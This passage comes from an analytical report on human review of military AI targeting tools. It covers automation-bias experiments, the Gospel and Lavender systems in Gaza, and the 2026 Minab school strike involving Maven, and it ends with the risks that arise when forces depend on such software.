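The careful reviewer helps about as much as a second independent sensor. The distrustful one approves the fewest targets by mistake but dismisses half of the launchers, some of which may then fire.

### Errors of commission and omission

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by approving a strike on a fuel truck that the software labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a convoy commander drives on because the map shows no threat ahead.

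Reviewers can't easily catch omissions, because nobody asks them about the vehicles the software didn't flag. The ten launchers it missed are among 9,415 unflagged vehicles. Someone who checked 100 of these at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one launcher, and would need to check about 630 for a 50 percent chance.

Very accurate software can also make errors of commission more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely find a mistake have little reason to keep looking. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls this habit "accept-and-forget thinking" and blames it partly on speed, because a quick answer seems to have been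 vetted already.

A large enough drop in attention can cancel out an improvement in the software:

| | Older software | Newer software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 10 | 12 |

These figures are invented, and attention may fall much less in a real headquarters. But they show why testing the software alone cannot predict how many mistakes will get past reviewers.

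### The West Point study

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on automation bias with military participants. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. Horowitz and Kahn had run an identical experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in that sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

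Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and some features were partly or wholly hidden. They first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

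The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By any count, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also much better at the task, answering 77 percent of practice questions correctly, while the public answered 52 percent correctly, which is barely better than guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remains in the adjusted figures, which account for this difference in skill as well as age, sex, trust in AI and familiarity with it. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to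 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, but they also show cadets changing their answers less often than the public. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group. In separate questions, cadets were more convinced than the public that AI has benefits and more worried about its dangers. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

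The tested and untested advisers were each right only half the time, so paying attention to test records, though a good habit, could not help anyone in this experiment. A participant who ignored all the advice would have lost little, so the study is better evidence of how well people resist bad advice than of how well they use good advice.

The apparent tie between cadets and the public on algorithm aversion is doubtful. According to the paper, the count covers rounds in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 is close to the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524), so the count seems to include cadets who already had the right answer. If so, the cadets probably disagreed with correct advice less often than the public did, because they were right more often to begin with, and were probably more willing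 to accept it when they disagreed.

The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and received a little course credit. The survey involved no combat stress and no lives were at stake. It took about 12 minutes, far too short for anyone to grow complacent as they might after months of good advice. It did not measure errors of omission. The two groups took part three years apart, and only one was entirely American. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the study cannot show that this teaching caused the difference.

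The order of events may matter most for a system like Maven. Participants gave an answer before receiving any advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees the yellow box along with the image. People probably find it easier to defend a judgement they have already made than to form one with the software's answer in front of them, so the cadets' 8.3 percent may be too optimistic for such work.

### Soldiers who distrusted the software

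Experiments closer to real targeting have also found less deference to software than many critics expected. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when they expected heavy harm to civilians. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

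This is good evidence that soldiers do not defer to software in every setting, but the study measured willingness to approve rather than ability to catch errors. A participant who refuses a strike that would kill many civilians may be right to refuse, whether a person or software recommended it. Convincing extra detail could raise approvals of wrong targets as well as right ones. People who know researchers are observing them may also take more care than they would at the end of a long shift.

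In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian experiment that compared decisions with right answers. The 81 participants, all trainee officers, watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those a vision model produces, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. Participants seem to have relied on their own judgement, perhaps because the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong.

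In one series of films, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper footage, participants chose correctly about nine times in ten when it was a rifle but only about three times in ten when it was a camera. They needed help, but correct labels made no measurable difference. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, and its result applies to people who can see the target for themselves, unlike an officer reading a symbol on a map.

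### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootings

Two wartime disasters show both kinds of failure. They involved air-defence weapons with much simpler software than Maven, but the crews also had to decide whether to trust what their screens showed.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation differs slightly on what the system provided. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to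 fire.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software misclassified it as a ballistic missile. British investigators found that the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little training in recognising false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

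Telling crews to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not be a sensible general rule, because the first might have saved the airliner and the second might have saved the Tornado. A quick way to check the classification against other evidence could have helped in both cases. On the Vincennes, that evidence was already in the ship's system, and someone needed to read the altitude again. The Patriot battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

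Kahn gives an opposite example, in which human intervention adds risk. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Relying on the computer works here because the task is narrow and the Navy has tested the system under the conditions in which pilots use it. Identifying an aircraft in a crowded war zone is a much more varied task.

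### Gospel, Lavender and the 20-second check

The fiercest dispute about human review concerns two systems Israel has used in Gaza. Gospel proposes structures as targets, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for example, could raise a person's score. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, quotes Israel's former military chief Aviv Kohavi as saying that analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day.

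+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that it was right about a person's link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described having "zero added value as a human" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, to make sure the target was a man.

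Such a check could reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother. The 90 percent figure may also have become too high. The same officer said that the army lowered the score it required on days with too few targets, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A sample tested at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one.

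The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify operatives or predict who was one, that the supposed system was "simply a database", and that its directives required analysts to examine every target independently. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture reported by +972 Magazine, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants. The directives could have required independent examination even if some units ignored them.

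The Washington Post's investigation, which drew on more than a dozen sources, supports parts of both accounts. It found that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, which contradicts the idea that every target got 20 seconds. But it also reported that the army reduced the pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. Some poorly trained soldiers, it reported, attacked people without confirming the prediction at all.

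Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they write that the early reports of seconds-long decisions were likely incorrect. The investigation supports only the weaker conclusion that such quick checks were not universal. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how common they were. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the claims cannot be fully verified without access to the systems.

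*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that the legal and ethical question is what happened after the software produced its lists of names and buildings. If enough analysts had then investigated each entry, the lists could have been a useful starting point, much like results from a specialised search engine.

The experiments with soldiers do not settle the matter either, because they tested people who were free to choose, while the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine mostly described orders. Someone who skips a check because commanders have dropped it is not showing automation bias, and training them to be more sceptical would achieve little. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, attributing such errors to decisions higher up in the organisation.

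Even a reviewer who correctly confirms that every target is lawful would do nothing to slow the destruction these systems can cause. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky argues that software that finds far more targets removes this practical limit.

### What an effective review needs

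The time a reviewer needs varies with the target, as the earlier figures on minutes per target showed. But extra time is of little use if the reviewer can see only the software's answer.

The reviewer also needs independent information. An approval that rests only on the software's own label only repeats that label, so it should not make anyone more confident. The Washington Post describes a case from northern Gaza, where a unit had to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings. Analysts estimated the number of people from the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided it by the district's usual population. If the result for a building was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander.

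Suppose that 4,000 people normally live in such a district and phone data suggest that 800 remain. That is 20 percent, so the district is marked green. But if 30 people are sheltering in one building, the district average will not show it. The phone count will also miss children without phones and anyone whose battery is flat. A commander who sees only the green light cannot discover either problem, however long the review lasts. A soldier who used the system said that telephoning the residents would have been slower but more accurate.

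Reviewers cannot weigh information properly if they do not know where it came from. Former senior officials told the Post that Israeli intelligence reports to commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. An individual analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but more senior people, who had more power to stop a strike, could not easily tell that there was such data to check.

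A third requirement is *authority to refuse*. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that superiors constantly shouted for more targets. Under that pressure, reviewers have to justify refusals but not approvals. Two former Israeli military leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had also weakened a culture in which junior analysts could take a warning straight to top commanders. Reviewers' objections have little effect if commanders can set them aside without giving a reason, as reportedly happened to warnings before the strike at Minab.

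Finally, reviewers need *feedback* on past errors to learn when the software tends to fail. In war, that feedback is very uneven. A strike on the wrong house may come to light, but if a reviewer dismisses a real launcher, usually nobody finds out. Headquarters can partly make up for this by having a separate team re-examine a sample of both approvals and refusals, or by mixing in a few old cases with known answers. The Israeli check of several hundred Lavender results was a reasonable start. If the army had repeated it each time it lowered the threshold, officers would have learned whether the 90 percent figure still held.

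Most of these conditions are outside the reviewer's control. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* therefore argues that the legal duty to verify targets applies at every stage, and that some precautions must come from people other than the final operator. The team that sets a confidence threshold, for example, decides how many false targets reach the reviewer.

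### Training, displays and second reviewers

Armed forces can try to improve review by training people, changing what reviewers see on screen or adding another reviewer. The evidence for these measures is limited, and the studies measured different things.

| Measure | Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | West Point cadets compared with the public | Followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% | Training may not be the cause |
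| Showing more detail about the evidence | *Black Box Warfare* | Gap between human and software advice disappeared | Measured approvals, not correct decisions |
| Adding AI labels to video | Dobos and colleagues | No significant effect on correct decisions | Small study, and participants knew that labels could be wrong |
| Second reviewer | None of these experiments tested it | Unknown | Benefit depends on independence |

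Training is linked to the largest measured difference in errors, but a short course may not be enough. In the nine-country survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If knowledge causes this pattern, a morning's introduction to Maven could make an officer more credulous. West Point's programme takes years, and training cannot give reviewers evidence they lack.

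Changes to the display are quicker to make. More detail about the sources seems to reduce unwarranted distrust, which would have been useful on the Vincennes. The Israeli experiments did not establish whether it also helps people notice wrong recommendations. The Australian result suggests that adding another label to the picture does little.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they judge independently of the first. If each independently catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations, only 4 percent get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second knows that a colleague has already approved the target, and therefore catches only 30 percent of what the colleague missed, 14 percent get through (0.2 × 0.7). If either reviewer can veto a target, they will also reject more real ones. When each wrongly rejects 10 percent of real launchers, two working independently will reject 19 percent.

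A headquarters could keep the second reviewer independent by hiding both the first reviewer's decision and the software's label until the second has recorded an answer. The West Point procedure was similar, in that people judged the aircraft before they received advice. This would be too slow for all 585 detections, but it may be practical for the few dozen that are about to become targets in a city.

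## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and an American target record still listed the site as a military facility. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about how that record led to a strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

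### What is established

The missiles were almost certainly American, although the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Eight munitions experts said a video appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that the targeting data was outdated, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

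SAN reports that Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including 120 children. Independent investigators cited by Shalev counted 157 deaths, including 123 children.

Satellite images show that the school and the base shared one compound in 2013. The Post's analysis dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a later Bloomberg investigation found that the work was apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Dozens of people seemed to be playing in the yard in images from December 2025, according to Antena 3's Romanian account of CNN's reporting. An analyst who compared the target record with a recent picture would have had good reason to doubt the record.

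The missiles also seem to have hit the building they were aimed at, so the mistake was in the choice of target. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, experts working for the United Nations concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring base explained the damage.

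### From an old record to a first-day target

Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. CNN's reports, also based on anonymous sources, add that commanders set aside warnings. The two accounts are fairly consistent, but some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets, so they do not count as independent confirmation. The table combines them, and its third column is a judgement about what would probably have been enough at each step.

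| Step | What failed | What could have stopped the strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2017, walls separate the school from the base, but the target record stays the same | Data, and the organisation that maintained it | A regular check of old records against new images | Satellite images and officials' accounts |
| In 2019, an analyst notes the changes in a separate system | Organisation and software: the note did not reach the main database | An automatic message to the office responsible for the record | Anonymous officials |
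| Before the war, analysts update other targets first | Organisation: too little time for the number of targets | A rule that no site joins the first-day list on an old record | Anonymous officials |
| Senior commanders set aside warnings about old intelligence | People | A new check, or a delay for the sites concerned | Anonymous officials |
| The record goes into Maven, and the site becomes a recommended first-day target | People, who expected the software to flag old data, and possibly software | A clear statement of what Maven did and did not check | Anonymous officials |
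| The site passes review and approval | Organisation: no civilian-harm specialist examined it | One reviewer with a recent image and the authority to refuse | Anonymous officials |

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main database of possible targets. Each target has a number and an office that is supposed to keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the office responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. If the division of work was unclear, each office could have left the entry to the other. The same person thought the volume of targets might have overwhelmed the DIA's analysts at Central Command.

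Accounts also differ on what planners thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the target list identified it as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Bloomberg later reported that the building's classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility had not been corrected. All of these descriptions are consistent with an entry made before the wall was built.

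The analyst had correctly noted the change more than six years before the strike, but the note was in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. Correcting the database entry would not have required advanced AI, since an ordinary message to whoever was responsible for it could have been enough, provided that person acted on it.

### Too many targets to check

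In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. Analysts had thousands of records to update and did not finish. CNN's sources said that many targets on the strike list were based on intelligence more than ten years old.

The analysts first updated what they called "higher-tier" targets. These were mostly mobile, such as missile launchers and aircraft, or were sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces. They updated fixed sites later. This made some sense, since a launcher's recorded position can be out of date within hours. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, so the coordinates alone would not reveal the change.

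The higher tier was also supposed to contain the targets that forces were most likely to strike first. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list, and the Minab site was hit on the first day, yet its record was evidently not considered important enough to recheck. Any site that moves up the strike list should also move up the list for checking, which would have prevented this mismatch.

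Comparing each site's record with a recent image might not have taken long. If there were 3,000 fixed sites to check and each took an analyst ten minutes, the work would take 500 hours, or about three working days for 20 analysts. Ten minutes would usually be enough to notice a football pitch and a playground, though not to discover a command post hidden in a basement. The real number of sites and analysts is not public, and good recent images may not have existed for every site.

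### The warnings about old intelligence

Warnings in the databases marked some Iranian target records as years out of date and in need of review, according to CNN's sources. SAN names the databases as MIDB, an older Pentagon system, and MARS, an AI-supported platform meant to replace it. A senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets without the review. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

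The warnings may have had little effect because there were so many. If a large share of the records are ten years old, a warning about age does not help a commander pick out the one that is a school. Reviewing every marked record would have meant a smaller or later first attack. A more useful warning would have combined the record's age with evidence of a change, such as the analyst's note from 2019, but that note was in the wrong system.

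However, commanders could have left the marked fixed sites for the second or third day, since a naval building would not move. The reports do not say whether anyone proposed that, or who made the final decision on Minab. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves such strikes, though the decision can go higher for sensitive targets.

### What staff expected from Maven

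The site then went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as one of those recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg.

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence on a target, and the officials said that people there relied too much on its AI. It is unclear why they expected this. It would be an unusual form of automation bias, because they relied on a check that the software may never have performed. When no flag appeared, they could take that as a sign that the record was sound.

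Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Some former senior officers with high-level clearances work for Palantir at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, where they keep the software running. The company and the command were therefore well placed to discover that some users misunderstood the product.

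By contrast, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), a legal analysis from the Netherlands, states that such platforms have functions that flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it, and that planners choose which datasets to use. If that was true of Maven as Central Command had set it up, the staff's expectation was reasonable and the failure was in the configuration. The analysis does not show which functions were switched on in February.

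Palantir has since added such checks. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the checks had already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible change, but there are no published figures on how many bad records Maven finds or how many good ones it flags by mistake. It also cannot find a note in a system it can't access. If commanders bypassed the earlier warnings because they were in a hurry, they could bypass these too.

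### The missing civilian-harm review

In recent years, specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed planned strikes. They mapped the target's surroundings, estimated how many civilians were there and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number of people doing it across the Pentagon from about 200 to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. ProPublica, cited by SAN, reported that the command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

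The team did not review the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so more staff alone would not have guaranteed a review. Such a review was not mandatory either.

The size of the cut matters because there were so many targets. If reviewing one target takes two hours, a team of ten needs 25 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while one person needs 250. A team of ten could have reviewed the targets for the first day during a long planning period, but not if most of them were added in the last week.

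As the officials told Bloomberg, it is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, but there is a good argument that it might have. The usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but if they all rely on the same database entry, together they may catch no more mistakes than one of them would alone. A civilian-harm specialist starts by asking who lives, works or studies near the site, and has to use other evidence to find out. In Minab, that evidence might have revealed the school, which operated openly.

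### Did AI cause the strike?

Several kinds of evidence suggest that AI was partly to blame. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on it contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Maven also left less time for someone to read the entry and question it. Without software that could process so many targets, planners might have attacked fewer fixed sites on the first day, and someone might then have checked this one before it was attacked.

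The case for an older human error is stronger. If the Post's dating of the wall is right, the record was already wrong before Project Maven began in 2017. People failed to correct it, stored the 2019 note where planners would not see it, and approved targets despite warnings. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had developed targets for a war with Iran over decades, and that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. No public evidence shows that a vision model mistook the school for a military building, or even that one processed an image of it.

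The outdated record was close to a necessary cause of the strike, while the Maven software may only have made it more likely. If the record had been correct, the strike would almost certainly not have happened even with the same software, because nobody would knowingly have nominated a school. The outdated record could easily have led to the strike without Maven, though perhaps later in the war.

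Maven copied a wrong entry quickly, which is a limited fault, but some people also seem to have checked less because they thought the software was checking for them. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Post that supplying current and accurate data had been the biggest challenge since Maven began. The time Maven saved on preparing lists could have gone to that task, but according to the officials, the compressed schedule used it up.

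Claims about the role of Anthropic's model Claude go well beyond the evidence. Two people familiar with Claude's use in Maven told the Post that the two systems together were speeding up the campaign. The Post also reported that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued coordinates during the planning. These reports don't establish that Claude produced anything about the school. The preliminary inquiry reportedly found that Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from DIA data, though they may have done so inside Maven. The Asser Institute, relying on New York Times reporting, considered Claude unlikely to be the main cause, but it wrote in March, before more detailed accounts appeared. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

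Maven's logs could settle the question if they record who or what nominated the site, how the software ranked it and whether a language model summarised its entry. Those logs are not public. It is also unclear whether Israeli intelligence contributed to the choice of target. The Israeli military says it found no connection between its forces and the strike.

### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in the town of Lamerd on the same day as the school strike. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

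The UN mission found that the United States aimed at the building while aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", and acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission did not find that anyone set out to kill schoolchildren. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Failing to do so is not automatically a war crime, as the Asser Institute explains, but a gross failure can be evidence of recklessness.

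The reported warnings matter here because a commander who has been told that a record is years out of date knows that it may be wrong. A defence lawyer might answer that a general warning about the age of records, which applied to many targets, did not reveal a particular risk to civilians in Minab. Which argument is stronger depends on the wording of the warning for this site and on who read it.

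The mission's report adds less on how the mistake happened inside the US military. Its investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. Civil society organisations thought verification failures and outdated intelligence were the most likely explanation, according to a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. The mission is not a court, although courts can use its findings.

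The US government rejected the report. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The Pentagon declined to comment on the substance because its own investigation was continuing.

### The unpublished Pentagon report

American officials have given several different public accounts. In March, President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran might have fired the missile. In June, he said that "mistakes are made" and "war is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. On 14 July, he told Fox News that probably nobody would ever be able to say what happened. *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports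 that Cooper told Congress the school stood on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school.

One of CNN's sources said that military officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises another CNN report. By early July, however, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the available intelligence.

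CNN's sources gave different reasons for this. One said the DIA's review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost the job.

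Central Command received the general's findings in April. It let only a few officers see the interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information. This made those commanders less likely to find any other old records with the same fault.

In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though they had not made a final decision. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress pressed Hegseth for answers that month, and draft defence bills in both chambers would force the report's release.

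On 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which cites The Atlantic. It was not known to have done so by early December. Iran announced the same day, 22 November, that it had begun legal action in the United States and four European countries over the strike. Some lawsuits had been filed and others were still being registered, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which cites Iran's Press TV.

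## What happens when the system is unavailable?

A headquarters that uses Maven every day gradually loses the ability to work without it. It comes to depend on networks, computers and the companies behind the software. In an outage, it would need skills that its staff no longer practise and colleagues whose posts may no longer exist. A single outage can expose all these weaknesses, though some take much longer to fix than others.

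| Dependence | How it forms | Rough time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and computing | Staff move their data from local files to shared servers | Minutes to days |
| Suppliers | One company's product becomes part of many tools | Months |
| Skills | Staff stop doing the work by hand | Weeks or months of practice |
| Posts | The force cuts or moves people whom the software made unnecessary | A year or more |

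The times are rough judgements, though the one for suppliers matches what happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

### How each dependence forms

Software that runs on a remote server is unusable when the connection to the server fails. On 24 July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's own software took its Starlink satellite internet service offline around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that the service was down along the entire front and that units had flown missions without video feeds, Reuters reported. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that commanding units through cloud services was a huge risk. A unit that loses its connection could run a small language model on a laptop, though such models did poorly in the legal tests described earlier.

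A force comes to depend on a supplier gradually, through many small conveniences. An officer builds a display in Maven, another unit feeds its reports into that display, and after a year nobody can list everything that would stop if Maven became unavailable. Croxton reports that Maven has replaced six to ten older systems. Once a force stops paying for an old system, the system's data feeds lapse and the people who could run it move on, so it no longer works as a backup.

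Manual planning skills fade because staff have no reason to use them on an ordinary day. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one US official has told staff not to bring in any product they have not run through AI at least once. The official reasonably wants staff to learn a new skill, but nobody seems to have ordered them to practise the old one, for example by producing one document a month without AI. Officers also change jobs every few years, so the successors of today's planners may never learn the manual method.

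Staff posts are the hardest thing to restore, because a cell that manages with 20 people will struggle to justify more in the next budget, and an experienced planner takes years to train. Armed forces have not made public how many posts they have cut because of Maven.

### Ten people and the work of 100

Suppose that software lets ten people do work that used to take 100. Without it, they can do at most a tenth of that work, because each person can again do only one person's work. If they are out of practice and work at 60 percent of the old speed, they can do 6 percent. By the same calculation, a cell of 20 that matches one of 2,000 could do about 1 percent.

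Jobs that build up during an outage still have to be cleared after the software comes back. The table is based on the assumptions that 100 jobs arrive every hour, the outage lasts six hours, and the restored software can handle 120 jobs an hour, which leaves capacity for 20 backlogged jobs an hour.

| Who works by hand | Jobs done per hour | Backlog after six hours | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
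| Ten people, out of practice | 6 | 564 | 28 hours |
| Ten people, in practice | 10 | 540 | 27 hours |
| Ten people and 20 trained colleagues from other offices | 30 | 420 | 21 hours |

A six-hour outage therefore disrupts more than a day of work. Practice makes little difference to the backlog, because ten people are too few however fast they work. Practice probably does more for the quality of the few jobs they finish. Adding trained people helps more.

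A real staff would prioritize jobs rather than take them in order of arrival. If it has agreed beforehand which ten jobs in each hundred are essential, it can finish those and drop many of the rest, some of which will have expired anyway. A staff that sets its priorities only after the system goes down will lose part of the six hours discussing them.

### The quarrel over Claude

Supplier dependence is the best documented of the four, because the Pentagon had to replace a supplier during a war. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier language model, one of the most advanced, on the US government's classified networks. Palantir began offering Anthropic's model, Claude, there in late 2024. According to CSIS, Claude handled all of Maven's language functions when the war with Iran began.

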